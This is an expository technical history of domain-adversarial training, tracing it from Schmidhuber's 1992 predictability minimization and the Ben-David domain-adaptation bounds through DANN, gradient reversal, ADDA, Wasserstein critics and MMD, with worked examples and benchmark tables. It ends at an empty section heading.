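# Domain-adversarial training and the removal of unwanted information from neural networks

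## Up to 2010: what it means to remove information, and the first ideas

Domain-adversarial training trains a neural network so that its internal features do not carry some chosen piece of information about the input, such as where the input came from. A second network learns to predict that information from the features, while the first learns to do its ordinary task and to produce features on which the second fails. The method took its present form between 2014 and 2016, when researchers wanted classifiers to keep working on data unlike their training data. Others later used it to hide personal attributes such as gender and, since 2025, to make networks forget particular training examples. The main ideas are older. Training one network to make another network's predictions of its internal code fail dates from the early 1990s, and the theory linking features that don't reveal an input's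 source to classifiers that still work on data from a new source dates from 2006 to 2010.

### A classifier for reviews from two shops

Suppose a company wants to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The reviews come from two online shops, one selling books and the other kitchenware, and the company wants the verdict to depend on the customer's opinion, not on the shop. Its network has two parts. The encoder turns the text of a review into a vector of, say, 100 numbers, called the review's features or representation. The task classifier turns the features into a verdict. Ordinary training adjusts both parts until the verdicts are mostly right, but it does nothing to keep information about the shop out of the features.

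The shop here is both a domain (a source of inputs with its own distribution) and an attribute (a property of each input, like its author's gender). To remove information about the shop from the features, the company adds an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict the shop from the features while the encoder is still learning. Each training step slightly improves the adversary and also changes the encoder so that the adversary does worse and the task classifier does better.

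After training, the company freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features which shop a review came from. With equal numbers of reviews from both shops, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so if the probe reaches 80 per cent, the leakage is 30 percentage points. The ideal is invariance, where the features have the same distribution for both shops and no classifier can beat guessing. The probe may have the same architecture as the adversary, but the encoder adapts to the adversary throughout training and cannot adapt to the probe because it is already frozen.

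In machine learning, "adversarial training" also commonly means training a classifier on images whose pixels have been changed slightly to make it give wrong answers. The aim is to keep its answers the same despite such changes. Domain-adversarial training leaves the reviews unchanged, and the opponent is a classifier that sees only their features.

### Why deleting the shop's name is not enough

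A simpler remedy would be to remove the shop's name from every review before encoding it. Research on algorithmic discrimination calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" or "blindness". A standard objection is that the remaining data can still encode the removed information, a problem that *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) lists as redundant encoding in its "catalog of evils". When a system bases its decisions on months or years of someone's online activity, membership in a demographic group may be "embedded holographically in the history" and can affect those decisions even if nobody recognises the encoding. Redlining, in which the neighbourhood stands in for the group, is a well-known case listed in the same catalogue.

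The stand-ins can be single features or combinations of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the names in a resume as an example of a single feature that reveals gender, and a person's browsing history as a revealing combination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that if an employer omits gender and ethnicity from resumes, the applicant's location may still encode them.

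This problem is worse for reviews than for resumes. A complaint about a deep fryer whose lid no longer closes plainly did not come from the bookshop. The company could also delete "fryer" and "lid", but there would always be more words to delete, and deleting "lid" would remove what the customer is complaining about. Removing the information from the features avoids this. The encoder still gets the whole review, and the adversary learns to find the stand-ins, including combinations that no person would have thought to list. However, the company must know the attribute of its training examples in order to hide it. This is slightly awkward in the fairness setting, since unawareness requires no such records.

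### Hiding an attribute, and suppressing a class of inputs

So far the aim has been to hide an attribute that every input has, such as which of two shops a review comes from. Neither shop is the reference for the other, so the encoder may move the features of book reviews towards those of kitchen reviews, do the reverse, or move both towards a third place, as long as the predictions stay right.

Now suppose the company discovers that a paid agency wrote a few hundred of its training reviews. The company wants the network to treat those reviews as if it had never been trained on them, and to treat everything else exactly as before. The agency's reviews are then a forget set, and the genuine training reviews are a retain set. This is suppression of one class of inputs, and unlike hiding the shop, it is lopsided because only one group's features should change. The features of the forget set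 should move until they resemble those of a comparison set, such as genuine reviews left out of training, while the features of the retain set should stay where they are.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, where the two domains are the forget set and a validation set from the same distribution. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (2026) does something similar with toxic and benign continuations of a prompt in a language model, and adds a term that keeps the model's treatment of benign text close to a reference.

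The anchor is needed because an adversary's error depends only on how well it can separate two sets of features. This error rises just as much when the good features drift towards the bad ones as when the bad ones move towards the good. Adversarial training alone therefore doesn't protect the inputs that should be treated as before, so any suppression method needs another way to protect them.

### Predictors against code units, 1992

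*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) addressed an unsupervised problem rather than either of these aims. The task was to find, from unlabeled inputs, a code whose components are statistically independent of each other. Such a code is called "factorial" because the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. For example, if two units in a factorial code are each on for a third of all inputs, both are on for a ninth. If they instead always agreed, one of them would be redundant and the code would not be factorial.

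The encoder in this design consists of n code units, each producing a number yᵢ between 0 and 1. Every unit has a predictor of its own, a small network that takes the outputs of all the other units and produces a prediction Pᵢ of yᵢ. The predictors learn to minimise their squared error. In the version Schmidhuber preferred, the code units learn to maximise the very same quantity, summed over all units and all input patterns:

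V = ½ Σ (Pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A good predictor outputs the average value of yᵢ given the other units, so its squared error is the variance of yᵢ minus the variance of the predictions. A unit can therefore raise the error in two ways, which is why the resulting code can be useful and not just erratic. The unit can vary more across inputs, which pushes it towards 0 or 1 and makes it informative. It can also make the best available prediction a constant, which happens when the other units carry no information about it. Schmidhuber conjectured that maximising V alone leads to a factorial code wherever a suitable one exists, but did not prove the general case.

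One of the paper's small examples has four patterns, which occur with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. A factorial code, in which each of two units is on a third of the time, gives V = 2. Another code also keeps the four patterns distinct, but its units depend on each other, and it gives V = 1.9. The difference is small, and gradient methods can easily settle on a wrong code whose V is close to the maximum. In ten runs the system found a factorial code seven times, and in the other three the code lost information about the input.

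Training can alternate between two passes. First the predictors learn for a while with the code fixed. Then the code units learn with the predictors fixed, which requires backpropagating the error through the predictors. Schmidhuber also noted a shortcut, which the experiments used. Because the predictors and code units share one objective, a single backward pass gives the gradient for all the weights. The program then uses gradient descent on the predictors' weights and gradient ascent on the rest, which the paper calls "just a matter of flipping signs". The gradient reversal layer in domain-adversarial networks performs the same flip.

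The paper warned that updating both sides at once can be unstable, because each side is climbing or descending a surface that the other side keeps changing. In the simultaneous version the predictors had ten times the learning rate of the code units. The results were mixed, and Schmidhuber called them illustrative:

| Task | Training | Runs that found a factorial code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 4 equally likely patterns, one input line per pattern | alternating | 8 of 10 |
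| 2 units, the same number of patterns as 2-bit inputs | simultaneous | 10 of 10 |
| 4 units, 16 equally likely patterns, one input line per pattern | alternating | 1 of 10 |
| 4 units, the same number of patterns as 4-bit inputs | simultaneous | 9 of 10 |

The input format and the training scheme changed together, so the table cannot settle which of them made the difference.

A remark about the predictors matters more today than the success counts, because it shows that a linear predictor can miss redundant information. Suppose one code unit is on exactly when one, but not both, of two others is on (the XOR function). That unit is completely redundant, but a linear predictor cannot detect this, so the code units receive no pressure to remove the redundancy. The predictor fails and the information remains. The experiments generally went better when the predictors had hidden layers, which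 allow them to compute non-linear functions. The contest removes only the information that the particular kind of predictor can find, and the same is true of an adversary trained to detect the shop.

The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, described predictability minimization as only a regulariser, an addition to some other task. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, disputes this, arguing that there was no other task. The 1992 experiments support him, since their code units maximised V and nothing else, although the same paper also describes variants with further terms, such as one for reconstructing the input. The disputed description fits domain-adversarial networks quite well, because they do have another task,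 and the contest with the adversary is a term added to it.

### Measuring the distance between two shops with a classifier

Predictability minimization makes each unit unpredictable from the other units, but it involves no domains and no outside label to hide. The reason to want features that do not reveal the domain came from another field, domain adaptation, which studies classifiers that are trained on one distribution (the source) and used on another (the target). In the shop example, the company might have plenty of kitchen reviews, but only its book reviews are marked as favourable or unfavourable. The company would then want to know how badly a classifier trained on the book reviews will do on the kitchen reviews.

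*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave an upper bound on that error in terms of the features. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) reworked and extended it. Both papers need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The textbook measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. It cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that no classifier in use could detect.

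Their replacement, the H-divergence, looks only at differences that some classifier can pick up. Fix a class H of classifiers with outputs 0 and 1, for instance all linear ones. Then

d(source, target) = 2 · max |Pr(h = 1 on source) − Pr(h = 1 on target)|

where the maximum runs over all classifiers h in H. (Strictly it is a supremum.) The value lies between 0 and 2.

This turns out to be a question about a domain classifier. Take 1,000 reviews from each shop, and suppose the best classifier in H outputs "kitchen" for 900 of the kitchen reviews and for 100 of the book reviews. The two rates are 0.9 and 0.1, their difference is 0.8, and the divergence is 1.6. The same classifier is wrong on 200 reviews out of 2,000, an error of 10 per cent. In general, with equal samples and a domain classifier whose error is ε, the divergence comes out as

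2(1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.10, this is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It is 0 when ε = 0.50, where the domain classifier does no better than chance, and reaches its maximum of 2 when ε = 0.

Finding the classifier with the lowest error is computationally intractable, even among linear classifiers. The 2006 paper therefore trained a linear classifier with a convex loss and put its error into the formula. The result is usually called the proxy A-distance. In the terms of the shop example, the domain classifier is a probe, because the features are fixed before it is trained.

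A trained domain classifier can do no better than the best one, so the proxy is at most as large as the true divergence on the sample. A value near 0 may mean that the domains overlap or that the classifier was trained badly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a lower bound and that a valid guarantee would have required an upper bound.

### The bound on target error

For any classifier h in H, the 2010 version of the bound states that, with high probability,

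target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · divergence + complexity term + β

The source error is the rate of wrong verdicts on book reviews. The company has labels for those reviews, so it can measure this term and train to reduce it.

The divergence is an H-divergence over a slightly richer class, which consists of all the regions where two classifiers from H disagree. The company can estimate it from reviews without verdicts, subject to the reservations above.

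The complexity term accounts for the finite size of the samples. It equals 4√((2d log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of unlabelled reviews from each domain, 1 − δ is the confidence, and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce. The term shrinks slowly as m grows. The linear classifiers in the 2010 experiments had a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews per domain and 95 per cent confidence, the term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million reviews per domain it is still about 0.86, so the bound is too loose to forecast a classifier's error.

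β, in the notation of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, is the error of the best joint classifier: the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single member of H achieves. For reviews there is reason to think it small. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a classifier giving positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones should do well on any product. But β cannot be checked without verdicts from the target, and a company that had enough of those would hardly need to adapt a classifier from books. If no classifier does well on both domains, good results on the source promise nothing about the target. (An encoder that forces features to match can itself bring this situation about.)

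The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint classifier, h*. On kitchen reviews, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on kitchen reviews differs from the rate on book reviews by at most half the divergence, because the divergence is twice the largest such difference. On book reviews, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on kitchen reviews is therefore at most its error on book reviews, plus half the divergence, plus β, the sum of the errors of h* on the two domains. The complexity term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from samples.

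This argument also requires the richer class. The 2006 proof applied the plain H-divergence to the region where h and h* disagree, but a single linear classifier cannot always mark out the region where two linear classifiers disagree. The 2010 version measures the divergence over exactly these regions of disagreement.

### From the bound to features that conceal the domain

The source error and the divergence are the two terms in the bound that respond directly to the choice of features in a way the company can measure. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tested how both terms change with the features, using a tagger that labels each word with its part of speech. The labelled source data were 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was a set of biomedical abstracts. They estimated the distance between the two domains from half a million unlabelled words from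 each. They compared the raw features (about three million yes-or-no properties of a word and its context) with a random projection of them down to 200 numbers, and with 200 numbers from structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur with a few "pivot" features that are common in both domains. The column for the domain classifier's error is calculated from the distances using the formula above.

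| Features | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Error of domain classifier | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.003 | 1.796 | 5% | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 44% | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 0.211 | 45% | 21.6% |

The random projection conceals the domain almost as well as structural correspondence does, but its tagger is by far the worst because the projection also blurred the distinctions between parts of speech. An encoder that gave every review the same features would reduce the distance to 0 and be useless. Low divergence helps only when source error is also low, which is why the bound includes both terms.

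The 2010 paper estimated the distance between reviews of several kinds of Amazon product and reviews of clothing. Classifiers trained on the more distant kinds made more errors on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, however, the distance alone was well above ½, which was too large to give any guarantee about the error.

Making domains indistinguishable is one way to get good transfer, but it is not necessary. Ganin and colleagues measured proxy distances on Amazon reviews by training linear classifiers to recognise the product type from half of the pooled features and taking the lowest error on the other half. They reproduced an earlier finding about denoising autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. These features made the product type easier to recognise than the raw text did, yet they transferred better. Ganin and colleagues comment that this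 "seems to contradict the theory", but the theory gives only an upper bound on the error, and the error can fall while the bound rises.

With those reservations, the bound can guide the choice of encoder. The divergence is small only when even the best domain classifier in H fails, so a good encoder produces features that let a task classifier succeed on the source but leave every domain classifier in H close to guessing. Until then, researchers had chosen features by heuristics and measured the distance afterwards. The 2006 paper ended by proposing to learn a representation that minimises the terms of the bound directly, and suggested starting with linear projections.

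This is harder than ordinary training because the divergence is defined as a maximum over domain classifiers. Whenever the encoder changes, the old domain classifier may no longer be the best one, and a low score against an outdated classifier is little evidence that the divergence is small. The domain classifier must therefore keep learning for as long as the encoder does. Schmidhuber's predictors needed continual retraining for the same reason.

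## 2014 to 2017: domain-adversarial neural networks

In 2014 two research groups turned this idea into a training procedure for neural networks. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, applied it to deep networks that classify images. A group in Quebec used networks with a single hidden layer and called them domain-adversarial neural networks, or DANN. The groups then merged their work in a joint paper by Ganin and colleagues, and DANN now usually refers to the method described there.

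### One encoder and two classifiers

Like the network in the two-shop example, a DANN has an encoder, a task classifier and an adversary, which both papers call the feature extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier. The adversary's output is the probability that the input came from the target. After training, the user discards the adversary and keeps the other two.

Half of every training batch comes from the source domain and half from the target domain. The task classifier learns only from the source half, since the target half has no class labels. The adversary learns from both halves, since every input has a domain label.

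Write F, T and A for the weights of the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. Training works on one quantity:

E(F, T, A) = Ltask(F, T) − λ · Ldom(F, A)

Ltask is the task loss, averaged over the source examples. Ldom is the adversary's average loss on the source examples plus its average loss on the target examples. The loss on a single example is −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. λ sets how much the encoder's training depends on the adversary.

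The method looks for a saddle point of E. At such a point, no change to F and T alone would lower E, and no change to A alone would raise it. Because Ldom has a minus sign in front of it, raising E means lowering Ldom, so the adversary simply learns to be a good classifier. The encoder has to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss at the same time. With a step size μ, the three updates are

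F ← F − μ (∂Ltask/∂F − λ · ∂Ldom/∂F)

T ← T − μ · ∂Ltask/∂T

A ← A − μ · ∂Ldom/∂A

Only the minus sign before λ in the first line is unusual. With a plus sign, the encoder would help the adversary, and the features of the two domains would move apart.

For the bound on target error to apply, the adversary must be able to find any region where two task classifiers disagree. Ganin and Lempitsky note that one could guarantee this by building the adversary from two copies of the task classifier, followed by a small network that computes the XOR of their outputs. In their experiments they used a simpler adversary, usually with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and they describe the choice as "somewhat arbitrary". The bound is therefore not guaranteed to apply to the networks they trained, although it motivated the design.

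### The gradient reversal layer

Standard software trains a network by descending a single loss, and it computes the gradients backwards from the output to the input. It has no ready-made way for one part of the network to climb a loss that another part is descending. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a special layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass the layer hands the features on unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

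R(f) = f

dR/df = −λI

Here I is the identity matrix. No function satisfies both equations, because the derivative of f with respect to itself is I. The paper therefore calls R a "pseudo-function". A programmer can still implement it in a few lines by writing the forward and backward rules separately. Ordinary gradient descent on Ltask + Ldom then carries out all three updates. Because the layer has no weights, it fits into almost any feed-forward network.

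The two papers differ in a detail that can cause mistakes when implementing the method. The joint paper's layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and λ stands in front of the whole domain loss, so λ also scales the adversary's update. But in the image experiments, the adversary's own λ stayed at 1. If it had started at 0, the adversary would have learned nothing at first.

### One step by hand

The smallest possible network has one number at each stage. Let the input be x = 1, from the target domain, which has the label 1. The encoder multiplies x by a weight w = 0.5 to get the feature f = 0.5. The adversary multiplies f by v = 2 to get a score s = 1, then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to get a probability of 0.731 that the input came from the target. The adversary is right with moderate confidence, and its loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313.

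Now the backward pass. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus the label, 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Multiplying by v gives the gradient on the feature, −0.538, and multiplying by x = 1 gives the gradient on w, also −0.538. A negative gradient means that a larger w would lower the adversary's loss. Ordinary descent would therefore increase w, and the reversal layer, by changing the sign, makes the same step decrease it. With a step size of 0.1, λ = 1 and v held fixed:

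| Update | Gradient used for w | New w | New probability of target | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descent | −0.538 | 0.554 | 0.752 | 0.285 |
| Reversal | +0.538 | 0.446 | 0.709 | 0.343 |

Real training also updates v. Its gradient is −0.269 × 0.5 = −0.134, which does not pass through the reversal layer, so v rises to 2.013. With both updates the loss is 0.342 instead of 0.343, because the adversary's update offsets a little of the increase caused by the encoder's. Halving λ would halve the encoder's step and leave the adversary's unchanged.

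### Setting λ without labels from the target

At the start of training the adversary knows nothing about the domains, and the gradient it sends back is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 to 1 according to the formula

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth, and 0.99 by the halfway point. The authors did not tune the 10, and they used the same schedule for all their image experiments.

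Ganin and colleagues used a fixed λ for the small networks on text. They could not choose it by measuring accuracy on the target, where labels are missing, so they used a method they call reverse validation. For each setting, they trained a DANN from source to target and used it to label the target examples. They then trained a second DANN in the other direction, treating those guessed labels as true, and measured its error on held-out source examples. If the first network's guesses are poor, the second will probably do badly on the source, where the true labels are available. They kept the setting with the lowest error.

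The earlier paper suggests a cruder check: preferring settings where the source error is low and the adversary's error is high. This agreed well with successful adaptation in its experiments. But the check assumes that when the adversary fails, the features of the two domains have become similar, which isn't always true.

### Results on Amazon reviews

The joint paper's text experiments resemble the example of the two shops. Ganin and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which make twelve pairs of source and target. Each network received 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. They compared a DANN with the same network without an adversary and with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. They did this with plain word features (which words and word pairs a review contains) and again with features from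 denoising autoencoders. The averages below come from their accuracies on the twelve pairs.

| Input | Support vector machine | Network without adversary | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word features | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Autoencoder features | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

On word features, the adversary improved nine of the twelve transfers, made two worse and left one unchanged. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better algorithm, but the average improvement was only 0.2 percentage points. From books to kitchen appliances, for example, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 77.9 per cent. The autoencoder features helped far more than the adversary did. Adversarial training clearly reduced the proxy distances between domains, which means the encoder had made the product type harder for a linear classifier to detect, but this did not improve accuracy much on these reviews.

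### Results on digits, traffic signs and office objects

The gains on images were larger. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and MNIST-M contains the same digits blended with patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Two of the transfers start from synthetic training images. One set has about 500,000 numbers generated for the paper from computer fonts, and the other has 100,000 traffic signs provided by a laboratory at Lomonosov Moscow State University. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on target images with their labels, as an upper bound.

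| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The adversary closed about 80 per cent of the gap for synthetic numbers and between 40 and 60 per cent for the others. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because they differ between versions of the paper. In the 2014 version, accuracy on the transfer from SVHN to MNIST rose from 59.2 to 71.1 per cent, which closed 29 per cent of the gap rather than 43.

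The method failed to adapt a network from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained on MNIST alone classified about a quarter of SVHN's house-number digits correctly, and adding the adversary did not improve on this. Ganin and colleagues plausibly suggest that because SVHN is more varied, an encoder trained on it already mixes the two domains to some extent, whereas an encoder trained on MNIST clearly separates them. Adversarial training seems to work best when the domains overlap somewhat from the start.

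The Office collection has photographs of 31 kinds of object from three sources: Amazon's product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Its largest domain has only 2,817 images, so training started from AlexNet, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection. From Amazon to webcam, accuracy rose from 64.2 per cent without adaptation to 73.0 per cent. Accuracy between the two cameras was already high, and rose from 96.1 to 96.4 per cent in one direction and from 97.8 to 99.2 per cent in the other. Late in training, target accuracy tended to fall while source accuracy was still rising, and it fell much more without the adversary. This suggests that part of the benefit came from reducing overfitting in general.

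### When the adversary becomes too good

A stronger adversary measures the distance between the domains more accurately, but the encoder learns only through the adversary's gradient, which almost disappears once the adversary is correct and nearly certain. The encoder therefore barely changes when the domains are furthest apart. In the worked example, if v is 20 instead of 2, the score is 10, the probability of the target is 0.99995, and the gradient on w is about −0.0009, some 600 times smaller than before.

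Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, describe this as a problem of early training, when the adversary learns quickly and the encoder has barely begun to respond. Their remedy, taken from generative adversarial networks, is to have the encoder minimize the adversary's loss on the wrong domain label instead of maximizing its loss on the right one. For a target input to which the adversary gives probability p of being from the target domain, the loss on the wrong label is −log(1 − p). In the example with v = 20, the gradient on w becomes about 20, and descending it moves w in the same direction as reversal would.

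Their method, ADDA, also gives each domain an encoder of its own. It runs in this order:

1. Train a source encoder and a task classifier on the labelled source images, and freeze both.
2. Copy the source encoder's weights into a new target encoder.
3. Train the adversary to distinguish source features from target features, and train the target encoder against it with the flipped labels.
4. At test time, pass target images through the target encoder and then through the frozen task classifier.

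ADDA moves only the target features, towards fixed source features. Suppressing one class of inputs requires something similar, because the features of the retained examples should not move either. But ADDA keeps the source features fixed by giving the source its own encoder, so the user must know the domain of every new input to choose the right encoder. A network that is supposed to forget some of its training examples has one encoder for all inputs.

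On digits ADDA did better than gradient reversal, most clearly between MNIST and USPS, a set of digits from American mail:

| Method | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | SVHN → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |

In a harder test, the source was ordinary colour images of 19 kinds of household object and the target was depth images, which record distance instead of colour. Adaptation raised accuracy from 13.9 to 21.1 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for a network trained on labelled depth images. The effect varied widely between kinds of object. Accuracy rose from 2.9 to 44.7 per cent for counters, fell for pillows and nightstands, and stayed at zero for three kinds of object that the network had never recognised before adaptation.

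ADDA both flipped the labels and used separate encoders, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to its advantage. Ganin and Lempitsky had tried flipping the labels with a shared encoder in 2014 and saw no significant improvement.

### An adversary that is confidently wrong

Gradient reversal has another weakness, which appears when we add a source input, x = −1 with domain label 0, to the one-number example. The feature of this input is −w, and by symmetry the adversary's loss on it equals the loss on the target input. The two domains have the same feature only at w = 0, where the adversary assigns both inputs a probability of 0.5 and its loss on each is 0.693.

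With gradient reversal, the encoder moves past the point of invariance at w = 0, because the adversary still associates positive features with the target and making w negative raises its loss further. The adversary now misclassifies both inputs, so its updates lower v. Once v falls below zero, negative features indicate the target, the adversary classifies both inputs correctly again, and the encoder starts to raise w. If the steps are very small and λ = 1, the pair (w, v) circles for ever, since w² + v² stays constant. With steps of ordinary size, it slowly spirals outward. This game never settles at its saddle point, w = v = 0, although Ganin and colleagues write that training with the reversal layer converges to a saddle point.

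At one point on the circle, w is −1.46 and v is 1.46. The adversary there gives each input's true domain a probability of only 11 per cent, and its loss is 2.24, more than three times the loss from guessing. But the source input has the feature 1.46 and the target input has −1.46, so reversing the adversary's answers identifies every domain correctly. A high loss therefore does not mean that the domain has become unreadable. The encoder should aim for the loss from guessing, and even that is evidence that the domain is hidden only if the adversary has had time to adapt to the encoder.

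The flipped-label loss does not fix this when both domains share an encoder. Tzeng and colleagues note that it leads to oscillation whenever both distributions are changing, because the adversary "can simply flip the sign of its prediction". They considered the loss safe to use in ADDA because the source features stay fixed.

An earlier paper from the same group had proposed a loss for the shared case. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015), the encoder minimises a domain-confusion loss,

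−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is exactly ½. The encoder then aims for an undecided adversary, and an adversary that is sure of the wrong answer is no better for it than one that is sure of the right answer. Training alternates between improving the adversary with the encoder fixed and lowering the confusion loss with the adversary fixed.

The three losses differ in how hard each pushes the adversary's score away from the right answer. If q is the probability that the adversary assigns to an input's true domain, the push is 1 − q for reversal, q for flipped labels and q − ½ for confusion.

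| Probability given to the true domain | Reversal | Flipped labels | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

Gradient reversal gives the encoder its weakest gradient when the domains are far apart and its strongest when the adversary is already wrong. The gradient of the confusion loss falls to zero when the adversary outputs a probability of 0.5, and changes sign beyond that point. The confusion loss is clearly better behaved in theory, but in the ADDA digit experiments it beat reversal only from MNIST to USPS, by 79.1 to 77.1 per cent, and lost the other two transfers by more than five points each. A better-behaved encoder loss evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate task classifier. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues gave one reason, that two domains can overlap as wholes while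 their classes are misaligned. Later work on class-conditional adversaries addressed this problem.

### Wasserstein critics

Another remedy for vanishing gradients is to have the adversary measure how far apart the domains are, using the Wasserstein distance, instead of classifying them. Once a classifier can tell the domains apart, moving them closer together barely changes its loss until they begin to overlap. If each domain's features are thought of as a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. If all source features are at 0 and all target features are at 10, the distance is 10, and it falls by 1 for every unit that the target features move towards the source.

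Trying every way of moving the sand is impossible, but the distance also equals the largest possible difference between a function's average on the source features and its average on the target features, where the function may not change faster than its input does. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, train a network to approximate this function. They call the network a critic, and its output is an unrestricted number instead of a probability. To limit how fast the output changes, they add a penalty whenever its slope departs from 1, both at the features and at random points on the lines between source and target features. They update the critic five times for every update of the encoder, which is trained to reduce both the estimated distance and the task loss.

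The extra steps make the method slower than gradient reversal. Shen and colleagues also prove a version of the usual bound that replaces the H-divergence with the Wasserstein distance, provided that the task classifiers' outputs can change only so fast as their inputs change.

### Matching statistics without an adversary

An alternative to the adversary is a distance computed directly from the two sets of features. *Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at about the same time as the first DANN papers, penalises the distance between the average source feature and the average target feature. This distance is its "confusion loss", which has little in common with the 2015 loss of the same name. Two sets of features can have the same average and still be very different. If the source features are −1 and 1 in equal numbers and the target features are all 0,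 both averages are 0 even though the two sets share no values.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids this by first mapping the features into a much larger space and comparing the averages there. In practice one never computes the mapping, only a kernel k(a, b), which is a measure of similarity between two feature vectors:

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 · average k(s, t)

Here s and s′ are independent draws from the source and t and t′ from the target. The formula compares similarity within the domains with similarity across them. With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average similarity in the example just given is 0.568 within the source, 1 within the target and 0.607 across the two, so MMD² is 0.355 and the measure now detects the difference. For suitable kernels, including this one, the MMD of two distributions is 0 only if they are identical.

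Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, added this quantity, multiplied by λ, to the task loss at the last three layers of AlexNet. They chose several layers because features become more specific to their training data towards the output, and matching only one layer would leave differences in the others. They also combined several kernels, since one kernel may be much more sensitive than another to a given difference. Comparing every pair of examples would take time proportional to the square of the number of examples, so they used an estimate that processes examples in groups of four and takes time proportional to their number.

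MMD doesn't require training a second network, so it avoids the oscillation that can occur when two networks are trained against each other. However, researchers must choose the kernel beforehand, whereas an adversary can learn which differences to detect.

Shen and colleagues compared these approaches on the Amazon reviews and on Office-Caltech, which has ten kinds of object from four sources. They also included a method that matches the covariances of the features, or how the features vary together. Each figure is an average over twelve transfers.

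| Method | Amazon reviews | Office-Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| DANN | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| Covariance matching | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| MMD | 81.2% | 92.0% |
| Wasserstein critic | 82.4% | 92.7% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the critic's lead over DANN to its more reliable gradients. That fits the results, but the critic also took five training steps for every step of the encoder, while DANN's domain classifier did not. The two methods without an adversary also beat DANN, and MMD came within a point of the critic on Office-Caltech. In the Office experiments of Ganin and colleagues, however, DANN beat the MMD network, scoring 73.0 per cent against 68.5 from Amazon to webcam.

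Results also vary with the experimenter. When trained on book reviews and tested on kitchen appliance reviews, DANN gained 0.1 points in Ganin and colleagues' joint paper and 5.0 points in Shen and colleagues' paper. Shen and colleagues used a larger hidden layer and reported the best result from a search over settings, while Ganin and colleagues chose their settings without looking at target labels. A difference of one or two points between methods in this literature probably means little.

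### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

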